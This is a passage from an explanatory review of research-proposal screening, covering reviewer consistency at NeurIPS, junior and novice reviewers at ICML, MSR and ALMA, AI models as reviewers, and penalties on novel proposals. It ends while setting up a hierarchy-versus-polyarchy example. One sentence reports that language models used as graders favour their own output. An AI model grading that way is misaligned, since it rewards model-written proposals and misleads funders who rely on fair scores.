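Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers, to see whether the 2014 reviewers had been right as well as consistent.

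Among the 414 accepted papers, Cortes and Lawrence found no detectable relationship between reviewers' scores and later citations (a correlation of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, 427 of them to other conferences and journals, and found a weak correlation of 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. Reviewers still made large mistakes, since the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

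The contrast between accepted and rejected papers may be less sharp than it looks. Accepted papers cover a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation. Nearly half the rejected papers are missing from the analysis, and if most of those were never published, the true link between low scores and low impact could be stronger. *Analyzing the Machine Learning Conference Review Process* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar analysis of ICLR 2020, which found weak correlations in both groups, 0.17 for accepted posters and 0.22 for rejected or withdrawn papers. That analysis had only a few months of citations.

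The 2014 reviewers also judged whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions that it might have a major impact on part of the field, a question that matters more for unconventional work. The two committees agreed less about this than about quality (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.55). Yet among accepted papers, these answers predicted citations slightly better than the quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers seem to have noticed something about originality that their quality scores did not capture, but whether a paper got credit for it depended heavily on who read it. A screen that uses only average quality scores would discard this information.

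Cortes and Lawrence also argue that if committees are going to make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones. Otherwise, the same kind of paper will lose every time. This is an advantage of noisy review for unconventional work, because an author who meets hostile reviewers one year may meet sympathetic ones the next. A very consistent screen with a bias against unfamiliar methods would not give that author a second chance. *APRES* (2026) reports that AI reviewers can be more consistent than the human NeurIPS committees, but they could just be repeating the same mistakes.

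### From papers to proposals

Reviewers of a paper can check a proof or look for a missing experiment, and some of the NeurIPS splits arose because only one committee had found such a flaw. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether the work will succeed and how much it would matter, and Forscher and colleagues found that grant reviewers agree especially poorly about significance. But grant reviewers can usually see an applicant's record, which gives them something to agree on, whereas NeurIPS hides authors' names.

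Research on grants finds broadly similar results. According to *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, earlier studies found that the choice of reviewers changes the funding decision for about 17% to 35% of proposals. Many funders also have lower acceptance rates than NeurIPS. If a funder supported 5% of proposals and its committees agreed only as much as the 2021 NeurIPS committees did, the normal model implies that a second committee would replace about 70% of the winners.

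*Evaluating Distributed Peer Review at the Volkswagen Foundation* describes a trial close to a consistency experiment. The foundation had applicants to a 2024 humanities and social sciences call review one another's proposals while a conventional panel judged the same ones. Social Science Space's *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding* (2025) reports that the applicants chose 10 proposals and the panel chose 11, with only three in common. However, nine of the applicants' 10 had made the panel's shortlist, and eight had reached its final meeting. Most of the disagreement therefore came at the end, among proposals that both groups thought were good. The numbers are small, and the trial doesn't isolate the effect of chance, because one group consisted of the applicants themselves.

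The NeurIPS committees had several reviewers per paper, an area chair, a discussion and a reply from the authors. A junior screen often has fewer readers and none of the other safeguards, so luck probably plays a larger part in it. Both NeurIPS committees came from the same pool of reviewers, so the experiments could not detect a prejudice that the whole pool shared. Such a prejudice would only add to the 580 joint rejections. The experiments also could not show whether juniors as a group reject work that senior experts would value, because neither compared committees of different seniority.

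## Do junior reviewers and AI models judge differently from senior experts?

Comparisons at large conferences mostly contradict researchers' frequent complaint that junior reviewers are harsher than senior ones. Students and professors gave nearly the same average scores, and area chairs preferred the reviews of some carefully chosen novices to those of experienced reviewers. But none of these comparisons tested how juniors treat unconventional work, and similar averages could hide a large difference in how the two groups judge it. AI models write reviews that scientists rate highly, but different models make many of the same criticisms, so an AI screen could reject the same kind of proposal every time.

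### Three measures of a good reviewer

A study can measure how good a review looks to readers such as the authors or an area chair, how closely the reviewer's scores match those of experts, or whether the scores are valid. People easily confuse these measures, but a long, courteous review can reach the wrong verdict, and a reviewer who disagrees with the experts may be right.

Screening depends mainly on scores, because they determine which proposals go forward. Two reviewers can have the same average score and still rank the proposals differently. Suppose a professor scores four proposals 8, 6, 4 and 2, and a student scores them 2, 4, 6 and 8. Both average 5, so the student is no harsher than the professor. But if the student's top two go forward, they are the two the professor liked least.

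### Students and professors at NIPS

In 2016 NeurIPS, then called NIPS, ran short of reviewers and asked each paper's authors to volunteer one. About 1,200 volunteers joined, 70% of them PhD students. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) compared 6,335 reviews by senior researchers such as professors, 3,938 by junior researchers such as postdocs and 3,354 by PhD students. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity.

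The three groups' average scores barely differed. The largest gap on any criterion was 0.07 standard deviations, and no gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Volunteers were slightly harsher than invited reviewers about clarity, the only criterion on which the two clearly differed.

Seniors reported more confidence than postdocs, and postdocs more than students. The gap between seniors and students was 0.36 standard deviations, about five times the largest gap in scores. Students also posted a little less in the discussions, and final decisions tended to agree with the reviewers who took part. Shah and colleagues could not tell whether the discussions caused those decisions. If they did, an odd paper's chances may have suffered when a student who liked it gave it a good score but didn't argue for it.

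A severe penalty on unconventional papers could go unnoticed in these averages, because such papers are rare. Suppose one paper in 20 is unconventional, and students score the novelty of those papers a full point lower than professors do, which is the difference between "poster level" and "sub-standard" on the NIPS scale. The students' average for all papers would then fall by only 0.05 points. The published distribution of novelty scores has a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the gap would be 0.07 standard deviations, no larger than the differences that the team treated as insignificant.

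Shah and colleagues also checked how often two reviewers who had read the same two papers ranked them in the same order. They found no clear difference between the invited and volunteer pools, but few pairs of reviewers had two papers in common. For novelty, the volunteers supplied only 49 comparisons, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

### The ICML novices

Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, tested much less experienced people at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. They advertised to master's and junior PhD students at five top American universities and received 200 responses. They asked each candidate to write a trial review of one of 19 unpublished papers, and 134 did so. With help from the papers' authors and an outside expert, they judged the text of each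 review without its numerical scores. They invited the 52 candidates who wrote the best reviews to join the conference's reviewer pool. Only 12% of them would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteer reviewers.

The novices then received mentoring, with a senior researcher to ask for advice, examples of how to lead a discussion, and extra reminders. Many of their first drafts criticised the authors instead of the paper, so the organisers told them to revise. Each novice reviewed three papers, while other reviewers averaged 5.4.

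The main pool contained two groups. The conference had invited one group, mostly more senior researchers, because of their experience or on a recommendation. The other group had nominated themselves. They were mostly early in their careers, but had published at least two papers at leading conferences and had reviewed before.

| | Selected novices | Self-nominated | Invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of review (characters) | 4,759 | 2,647 | 2,953 |
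| Average first score (1 to 6) | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Joined the discussion of a paper | 68% | 54% | 60% |
| Updated the review after the authors' reply | 61% | 34% | 47% |
| Area chairs' rating of the review (1 to 3) | 2.26 | 2.02 | 2.11 |

The novices did best on every measure of effort and in ratings from the area chairs, who did not know which reviewers were novices. The novices were also no harsher than the other reviewers. The self-nominated group was slightly more lenient than the invited one, which again contradicts the complaint that junior reviewers are harsh.

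But the self-nominated junior reviewers, who had neither passed a trial nor received mentoring, wrote reviews that were rated slightly lower than those of the invited reviewers, and they participated less in discussions. A funder that recruits whichever students are available should therefore not expect the results in the first column.

Selection and mentoring may not explain the whole advantage either. The novices had fewer papers to review, and those papers matched their interests better. People may also try harder the first time they review. Stelmakh and colleagues point to NeurIPS 2020, where first-time reviewers wrote better-rated reviews than people who had served at large conferences before. Nobody told the area chairs what "quality" meant, so some may have rewarded length.

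The experiment measured the apparent quality of the reviews and their average scores, but did not test whether a novice and an expert would rank the same papers in the same order. Stelmakh and colleagues warn against replacing experienced reviewers with novices, and suggest that juniors check technical details such as proofs while seniors judge a paper's broader importance. A junior screen of short proposals almost reverses these roles, because there may be no proof to check and the juniors have to decide whether a proposal is important enough for an expert to read.

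### Mixed reviewing at MSR and ALMA

The 2025 conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR), a software-engineering meeting, gave juniors a share in its decisions by assigning two regular committee members and one junior to 110 of its 157 papers. Tantithamthavorn, Novielli and colleagues (2025) report in *Blended PC Peer Review Model* that the organisers chose 110 juniors from 248 applicants, favouring those near the end of their PhDs, and trained them. Each junior reviewed one paper. Regular members gave an average score of 2.26 and juniors 2.18, a difference the organisers did not consider substantial.

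In a survey, authors who did not know which review came from the junior rated 70% of the juniors' reviews as good or better, compared with 59% of the regular members' reviews. Only 18% of authors responded, and they rated just 43 junior reviews, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Like the ICML ratings, the survey measured how good the reviews seemed to readers.

The juniors did less well in discussion. On three papers, the two regular members disagreed and the junior lacked the confidence to take sides. The organisers had to bring in a fourth reviewer each time, even though each junior was an expert on the paper's topic. Such reluctance could weaken a champion rule, which works only if a reviewer who likes an unusual proposal is willing to say so strongly. A screen could make that easier by collecting juniors' scores privately, so that they don't have to contradict a senior colleague.

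The best evidence on whether junior and senior reviewers rank the same work alike comes from astronomy. Panels of mostly senior researchers used to decide who could use the telescopes at ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. In 2021, ALMA moved most proposals to distributed peer review. Each applying team names one member, who may be a student, to rank ten rival proposals, and every proposal receives ten reviews. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) uses the reviewers' PhD dates to compare career stages.

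When two reviewers had read the same two proposals, they agreed on which was better between 55.7% and 56.9% of the time, depending on their career stages, compared with 50% by chance. Pairs made up of a student and a very senior astronomer agreed least, but only by about one percentage point. If judgements follow a normal distribution, these figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.18 for those pairs and about 0.22 for the career stages that agreed most. Individual reviewers for the Norwegian funders agreed with one another about as much.

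A student's ranking predicts a senior astronomer's almost as well as another senior astronomer's does, but mainly because the seniors agree so little among themselves. ALMA compensates by averaging ten reviews. With a correlation of 0.2 between reviewers, the Spearman-Brown formula gives ten reviewers a combined reliability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for two. A funder that copied ALMA's use of students without its ten reviews per proposal would lose most of the benefit of averaging.

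ALMA also asked reviewers to rate one another's written comments without telling them who wrote them. They rated 54% of reviews as high quality and 10% as low quality, and the ratings did not depend on the writer's career stage. Reviews by people who said they knew little or nothing about a proposal's topic were rated about as highly as specialists' reviews. Either knowing the topic adds little to a review, or readers cannot tell from the text whether the reviewer knew it. If the second explanation is right, the ratings from ICML and MSR are also less reassuring.

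The change in review system did not narrow the range of subjects that ALMA favoured. Under both systems, the top 15% of proposals covered an average of 87% of the observatory's science keywords. But a proposal can use a common keyword and still take an unusual approach, and Carpenter and Corvillón acknowledge that their measures do not capture conceptual novelty or support for risky subfields. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names at about the same time, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of letting students review.

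None of these four comparisons followed the submissions to see whether juniors or seniors had better predicted their worth, and none looked separately at how each group treated unconventional submissions.

### Juniors and papers with a history of rejection

The candidates in the ICML trial were also unknowingly part of a second experiment, reported in *Prior and Prejudice* (2020). Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues randomly chose about half the reviewers and told them, in a short checklist on the first page, that NeurIPS had rejected the paper the year before. The others saw the same papers without that line. The analysis covers 133 reviewers and 19 papers.

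Reviewers who saw the notice gave scores 0.78 points lower out of ten (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Both groups read the same papers, so differences between papers cannot explain the gap. Scores for quality, clarity and significance all fell. Originality scores fell least, by 0.21 points out of five, and that drop was not statistically significant in the team's main test. Reviewers who saw the notice were as confident in their scores as those who did not.

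A drop in score of less than one point can decide the outcome when many submissions are close to the cutoff. Stelmakh and colleagues cite data from ICML 2012, where papers averaging 2.67 out of four were six times as likely to be accepted as papers averaging 2.33.

The effect may arise because novices assume that the people who rejected the paper knew more, and so look for the flaws those people saw. This would especially harm unconventional proposals, which are probably rejected more often than ordinary ones before they find a sympathetic reader. However, the experiment included no senior reviewers, so they may react the same way. Funders can avoid the problem by hiding a proposal's past rejections from its first reviewers.

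### AI models as reviewers

AI models have improved quickly as reviewers. The largest test so far took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote one clearly labelled AI review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and the conference kept all its human reviewers, so the test showed what people thought of the reviews but not whether the system would have passed the right papers.

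In a voluntary survey that drew 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points they had not considered. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, and the most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. In a test with planted errors, the system found 76% of those in papers' technical content but only 45% of those concerning their significance. The system is therefore more useful for checking a finished paper than for deciding whether an unusual idea is worth pursuing.

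In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, while the best-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported.

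The AI reviewers commonly had a limited grasp of methods specific to a subfield and exaggerated small problems. Both weaknesses would matter for unconventional work. A reviewer unfamiliar with a sound method, for example, may mistake it for an error. But all 82 papers had already been published, so the study could not measure how often an AI reviewer would wrongly reject good work. It also used models from late 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

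Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025 for research done mainly by AI, used AI models to decide which papers human experts would review. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48. Because no expert reviewed the other 174, nobody can calculate the screen's miss rate.

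The models differed greatly in strictness. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 4.23, so with the same cutoff, Gemini alone would have passed many more papers than GPT-5 alone. On papers that also had human scores, GPT-5's scores differed from the human ones by an average of 0.91 points and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only their positive results.

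The organisers had adjusted the models' instructions until the models' scores tracked human scores on past ICLR papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) also uses ICLR decisions to test an automated reviewer, and concludes that such systems can give feedback in line with average expert opinion. Matching the average is a reasonable aim for most submissions, but when experts disagree about an unusual proposal, a model that does so will give it a middling score, and the funder won't learn that one expert might have championed it.

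Language models used as graders also tend to favour their own output. In a screen, that preference would reward applicants who let a model write their proposals.

### Why one model's mistakes add up

Averaging several readers' scores helps less when the readers make similar mistakes. If each of k readers makes errors with variance σ², and any two readers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their scores has this error variance:

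σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

When readers' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging three readers' scores cuts the error variance to a third. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.6, three readers cut it only to 73% and ten to 64%, and no number of readers can bring it below 60%. Asking one model to score a proposal ten times is like using ten readers with a very high ρ. Averaging the scores reduces the random variation between runs, but any bias in the model remains.

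Different AI models tend to agree with one another more than human reviewers do, so using several helps less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that two AI reviewers of the same paper shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. At Agents4Science, the three models' scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another, higher than most of the figures for human grant reviewers. The scores alone cannot show whether the models recognise quality more consistently than people do or share blind spots.

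Shared blind spots would be especially harmful to unconventional proposals. Three independent juniors who each have a 40% chance of liking a good but unusual proposal would pass 78% of such proposals under a champion rule. A model that approves 40% of them and gives the same verdict each time would still pass only 40% if the funder ran it three times. The difference grows when applicants try again elsewhere. Only about 5% of these proposals would fail at both of two funders that each used three independent juniors, compared with 60% if both funders used the same model.

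In practice, junior reviewers' judgments are not fully independent, especially if they studied in the same department. AI assistance could make them less so. For *ReviewFlow*, Sun, Chan and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten novice reviewers, who said they lacked guidance on judging a paper's quality. They then built a tool that prompts reviewers with questions and related papers as they read. In a test with 16 inexperienced reviewers, the tool led to fuller reviews that identified more strengths and weaknesses. But if every junior on a screen relied on prompts from the same model, they might all look for the same faults, and three reviewers could provide little more information than one.

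A model's biases are easier to study than those of a group of students. A funder can run the model on thousands of old proposals, look for the types it rejects too often, and change its instructions. The funder can also use the model only to rescue proposals that human readers have rejected. In that role, a biased model would rescue fewer unusual proposals than it should, but it could not remove any.

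### What funders have published

The "la Caixa" Foundation put its AI screen into regular use after the 2022 trial that Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe. Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz explain in *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* that the algorithm is used to identify immature proposals before they reach peer review. In 2025 it flagged 122 of 714 applications as having a low chance of success, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, Briefly's summary of a news report. That is 17%, compared with 21% in the trial. Under the foundation's 2026 guidelines, three or four reviewers from the same or a closely related field assess each proposal that reaches the next stage.

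The number of flagged proposals shows how strict the model is, but not how many good proposals it screens out. The foundation no longer sends every eligible proposal to full review, so it would need an audit sample to estimate that number, ideally one with extra proposals that look unlike past winners.

Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test on more than 200 past applications to a Stanford programme. AI was as good as generalist reviewers at spotting the proposals the programme eventually funded, although it shortlisted slightly different ones. The programme's staff suggest that the AI may have noticed something they missed. The test cannot confirm this, because it counts only funded proposals as successes. A good proposal that the generalists wrongly rejected in the original round could not have won funding, so a model would get no credit for shortlisting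 it.

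## Do reviewers mark down unconventional proposals?

Most studies of grant review find that novel work gets lower scores, or wins funding less often, than comparable ordinary work. In the best study, the penalty falls mainly on the most novel proposals, and it appears small or absent until researchers adjust for differences in topic and track record. Nearly all the evidence concerns experienced scientists, not juniors.

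### A randomised test at a medical school

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real competition for ideas about endocrine disease at an American medical school, which received 150 proposals of about six pages each. The team recruited 142 faculty members, roughly half of them senior and half junior, and gave each a random set of 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact, for a total of 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reading it.

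To measure novelty, the team hired a librarian to label each proposal with terms from the standard vocabulary for indexing medical papers. A typical proposal received about 12 terms, which form 66 pairs. The team ranked the proposals by the share of their pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of about 21 million papers. They also measured how far each proposal was from each reviewer's own research by comparing the proposal's terms with those on the reviewer's papers.

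The reviewers closest to a proposal's topic gave it the lowest scores, about one point below those of the most distant reviewers (the estimates are 0.86 and 1.10). The team assigned proposals at random, so differences between the proposals cannot explain this gap.

This counts against the assumption that experts are the safer reviewers. If a funder sends one proposal to a specialist and a rival proposal to someone from a neighbouring field, the one sent to the specialist may score up to a point lower for that reason alone. But Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists judge better because they notice flaws that others miss. When the team ranked proposals using only the score from the reviewer whose expertise was closest to the topic, the proposals moved an average of 32 places from their rank by average score. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places, and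 one person's score is noisy, so a large shift was likely anyway. But when the team statistically removed some of the noise, the two rankings of the strong proposals differed more, which suggests that the specialists were responding to real differences between proposals. The team did not follow the projects to check whether the specialists were right.

The estimated penalty for novelty was larger, at 2.67 points (about one standard deviation) between the least and the most novel proposal. Reviewers seem to like some novelty but not a lot. Scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth. Specialists and outsiders did not clearly differ in how much they penalised novelty.

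The novelty result is less secure than the one for distance. The team could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was, so they adjusted for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic, and features such as the number of references. They had these details only for applicants from the host university, which left 689 scores, or around 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. Without adjustment, the drop was 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so it could easily be due to chance.

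Boudreau and colleagues prefer the adjusted figure, and point out that adding further controls did not shrink it. That is reasonable, but with so few proposals and so many topic labels, the adjustments may have absorbed most of the differences between proposals and left the estimate dependent on a handful of proposals. The two figures also measure different things. The adjusted figure estimates how much reviewers discounted novelty in otherwise similar proposals, whereas the unadjusted figure describes the scores the school would have seen, in which novel proposals as a group did almost as well as the rest.

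Reviewers' scores varied no more for novel proposals than for ordinary ones. This is discouraging for methods, such as a champion rule, that rely on disagreement between reviewers to find unusual ideas.

### Risk and disagreement

Reviewers may penalize unconventional proposals partly because they dislike risk. In *Assessment of Grant Peer Reviewers' Tolerance for Risk in Research Proposals*, Gallo and Schmaling asked 605 reviewers to score an imaginary proposal based on mock comments from another reviewer. Each person scored a version with no special risks and a version in which the investigator had little experience of leading research, the approach lacked pilot studies, or both.

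Compared with the safe version, the odds of a worse score were 15 times as high with the inexperienced investigator, 22 times as high without pilot studies and 36 times as high with both. These estimates are very imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 3 to 66), but even the lower bounds are large. When the comments mentioned risks, scores for significance and innovation also had less bearing on the overall score. Reviewers who scored high on openness to experience, a personality trait, were no more forgiving, so funders probably cannot solve the problem by recruiting adventurous reviewers.

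These risks are distinct from novelty, but unconventional proposals probably carry them more often, since pilot results are hard to get for a method few people have tried.

Krieger and Nanda (2021) found a similar preference for safety inside a large drug company. Evaluators scored early-stage ideas on five attributes, then divided hypothetical money among the ideas. They penalised ideas that scored high on some attributes and low on others. As a result, ideas that looked risky but potentially very valuable tended to lose to safer ones.

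Scientists are more tolerant when choosing between projects that others have already scored. Agencies such as the NIH rank proposals mainly by average score, which ignores how far reviewers disagreed. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would do the same. They showed 313 NIH-funded biomedical researchers the titles and abstracts of real projects, with invented scores from 30 reviewers, and asked them to rank four at a time.

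The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation made a project 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen. But the researchers also preferred projects that divided reviewers, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores added 1.8 percentage points. For example, two projects in the experiment both averaged 6.3 out of 9. A ranking by average score would put both near the middle, but a ranking by the researchers' preferences would put the more divisive one at the 63rd percentile and the other at the 44th.

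Researchers whose own grants overlapped most with a project's topic had the strongest preference for projects that reviewers disagreed about, while researchers well outside the topic gave that disagreement almost no weight. Carson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of a funder's decisions would change if it adopted the preferences of the more expert participants.

The experts in this experiment seem to contradict the harsh specialists at the medical school, but the two groups had different tasks. A specialist may find more faults in a proposal and also know that informed people can disagree about how much those faults matter. Someone who screens proposals without knowing the topic is more likely to go by the average.

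This evidence is limited because only about 9% of the scientists the team contacted took part, and their choices had no consequences. The experiment also doesn't show that divisive projects turn out better or are more novel. In a separate experiment, 250 other scientists chose four projects and then had to drop one because of a budget cut. They tended to drop one with more divided scores than those they kept. If funders behave the same way, divisive proposals will fare worst when money is tight, which is also when funders have most reason to screen.

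### Seeing other reviewers' criticism

Showing reviewers each other's scores can remove disagreement before a funder can use it. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments in which 369 reviewers scored 97 medical research proposals. Most reviewers then saw invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise their own. The scale for overall scores ran from 1 to 8 in one experiment and 1 to 9 in the other.

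Reviewers who saw lower scores than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Part of this gap arises because reviewers who had given very high scores could only see lower ones, and had more room to lower their own scores than to raise them. Among reviewers with middling scores, who could see either, the cut was 0.63 points and the rise was 0.56. When the team compared different reviews by the same person, the gap was wider, with a cut of 0.91 and a rise of 0.51. Reviewers are probably biased towards criticism, but by less than the gap between 0.76 and 0.45 suggests.

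In 160 cases the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' real scores. In these cases, a quarter of reviewers lowered their scores and 9% raised them. Based on these cases, the revisions would have replaced four of ten winners in one competition and two of five in the other. Scores also became less spread out.

Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky or novel the proposals were, so the danger to unconventional work is inferred from the reviewers' written comments. Reviewers who had seen low scores concentrated on finding weaknesses. A second look of that kind would most hurt proposals with large strengths and obvious weaknesses. A screen can avoid the problem by collecting every reviewer's score before showing any reviewer the others' scores.

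### Novel researchers at the European Research Council

The European Union set up the European Research Council (ERC) in 2007 to fund high-risk, high-gain research, and told its panels not to avoid risk. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) examined the ERC's decisions on about 8,700 applications from 2007 to 2013. They had no access to the proposals, so they measured the novelty of each applicant's earlier papers. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and as more novel if those journals had little in common. About 14% of applicants had published at least one paper in the previous five years that ranked among the most novel 1% in its field.

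In the raw figures, applicants with a highly novel paper won grants about as often as other applicants. But they were also more likely to have a very highly cited paper, which roughly doubled an applicant's chances. Publishing more also raises the odds of having at least one novel paper and of winning a grant. After adjusting for citations, number of papers, field, country and similar factors, Veugelers and colleagues found that applicants with a highly novel paper were clearly less likely to win.

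The ERC also screens applications before full review. Each panel receives 100 to 200 applications. In the first stage, panel members read a short proposal and a CV, and pass about a fifth of applicants. In the second, outside experts help them assess full proposals, and about half succeed. The table applies the study's estimates to an applicant who would otherwise have these typical chances.

| | Without a highly novel paper | With a highly novel paper |
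|---|---|---|
| Passes first stage | 20% | 16% |
| Passes second stage | 50% | 45% |
| Wins a grant | 10% | 7% |

Veugelers and colleagues expected novel researchers to fare worse in the hurried first stage, because panels might rely on quick signals such as journal rankings. The estimated penalty was slightly larger in that stage, but the difference between the stages was not statistically significant. Senior scientists made the decisions at both stages, so the results do not show what would happen if students ran the first.

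Even among highly cited applicants, those with a novel record were less likely to win than those without one. The journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), reports that this penalty was strongest for early-career applicants and for those outside top institutions. Unsuccessful early-career applicants went on to publish less work that was highly novel, which the team cautiously interprets as a sign that they had learned novelty is not rewarded. If that is right, rejecting unconventional proposals at screening will also reduce how many are submitted in later rounds.

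Other work has similar findings. *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2021) found that researchers with a record of novel work were more likely to apply to a Swiss programme, but got lower ratings and fewer grants. *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, a 2025 conference poster by Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz, reports that ERC grantees' work was no more novel than that of equally excellent applicants who were not funded, though this concerns what grants achieve more than how panels choose.

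### Could the penalty be deserved?

Novel proposals may be worse on average. Many combinations of ideas are new because they don't work, and Boudreau and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this explanation out. They argue that if scores reflected true quality, novel proposals should also have received more varied scores, because their results are more variable. This argument is weak because reviewers who all see a 10% chance of a breakthrough and a 90% chance of failure may all give the same middling score.

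Published papers offer some evidence that novel work is not worse. According to Veugelers and colleagues, earlier research on the novelty measure they use found that highly novel papers had more citations on average than other papers, and were more likely to be among both the most and the least cited. Highly novel papers also took longer to gain recognition and tended to appear in less prestigious journals. But this research covers only published work. If reviewers had rejected the worst novel ideas, the remaining ones would look good even if the original pool was poor.

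The measures of novelty are also crude. Counting new pairs of keywords gives a high score to an incoherent proposal that combines unrelated topics, and a low score to a radical argument in familiar vocabulary. Measures based on reference lists have a similar weakness, and at the ERC they measured the applicant's earlier papers rather than the proposal, which may be more or less novel than those papers.

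These errors distort the results in different directions. Random mistakes about which proposals are novel tend to hide a penalty, because they mix ordinary proposals in with the unusual ones. Labeling incoherent proposals as novel can make reviewers appear to penalize novelty when they are penalizing incoherence.

Comparing the text of proposals could help identify unconventional ones. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) measures how far the wording of education research projects departs from that of earlier projects funded by the same division of the US National Science Foundation. This describes the proposed work directly, but the study covers funded projects, so it cannot show whether reviewers rejected the most unusual ones. Such a measure also depends on what the funder has supported before, so a proposal that uses a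 standard method will look novel if the division has always avoided that method.

Not every study finds a penalty. Veugelers and colleagues cite work by Carayol and Lanoë on French programmes for new research areas, in which researchers with a record of novel work applied more often but were no more likely to win funding. The programmes did not reward novelty, but this isn't evidence that they penalised it. Veugelers and colleagues also cite a Japanese study in which competitive grants were more likely to select novel ideas from senior researchers and men than from juniors and women. Reviewers may accept an unconventional idea from a senior researcher that they would reject from a junior one.

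### Do juniors penalise novelty more?

These studies, like the conference comparisons of students and professors, do not report whether junior reviewers treat novel work differently from senior ones. Boudreau and colleagues came closest. They recruited equal numbers of junior and senior faculty and found that seniority made no clear difference to the effect of a reviewer's distance from the topic, but they did not report the same test for novelty. Their junior reviewers were also accomplished medical researchers, not students.

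The existing data are probably enough to answer the question for faculty. Junior and senior reviewers scored the same proposals, so comparing them would not require the adjustments that make the main novelty result uncertain. If juniors scored the most novel fifth of proposals lower than seniors did, after allowing for each group's general strictness, the quality of the proposals could not explain the difference. All 2,130 scores together should be enough to detect a gap of roughly half a point.

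The other studies use "expertise" or "rank" differently. Carson and colleagues assessed expertise by how closely a researcher's grants matched a project's topic, and a final-year PhD student might score higher on this than a professor. Lane and colleagues compared tenured and untenured faculty and found little difference in their average revisions, but did not test whether criticism affected one group more than the other.

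The indirect evidence is mixed. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that experts misjudge very novel ideas because they interpret them using what they already know. Junior reviewers have less established knowledge to mislead them, and those who know little about a topic may be more lenient. But juniors may not know enough to see why an unfamiliar method would work, and may be easily swayed by other people's doubts, as the ICML novices were when they learned that a paper had been rejected before.

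A funder could test this by randomly assigning the same set of proposals to students and senior experts, and including more highly unconventional proposals than it normally receives. It would need to decide which proposals were unconventional before anyone scored them. Otherwise, reviewers' dislike of a proposal might influence whether it was classed as unconventional or merely bad.

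## How does adding a first filter change a proposal's chances?

Adding a first filter reduces the number of bad proposals a funder accepts and increases the number of good ones it rejects, even if the filter's reviewers are as competent as the experts. How much the filter lowers an unconventional proposal's chances depends mainly on whether the experts would have liked the proposal and on how the filter combines its reviewers' opinions. With the same two reviewers, a disputed proposal can have a 43% chance of passing under one rule and an 88% chance under another.

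### Hierarchies and polyarchies

People who judge projects make mistakes, and the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how the arrangement of the judges affects the mistakes an organisation makes. They compared two extremes, hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, any one of several judges can approve a project, so a second judge may still approve a project that the first rejected.

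Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals, 20 of them good, and each judge independently approves 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones.

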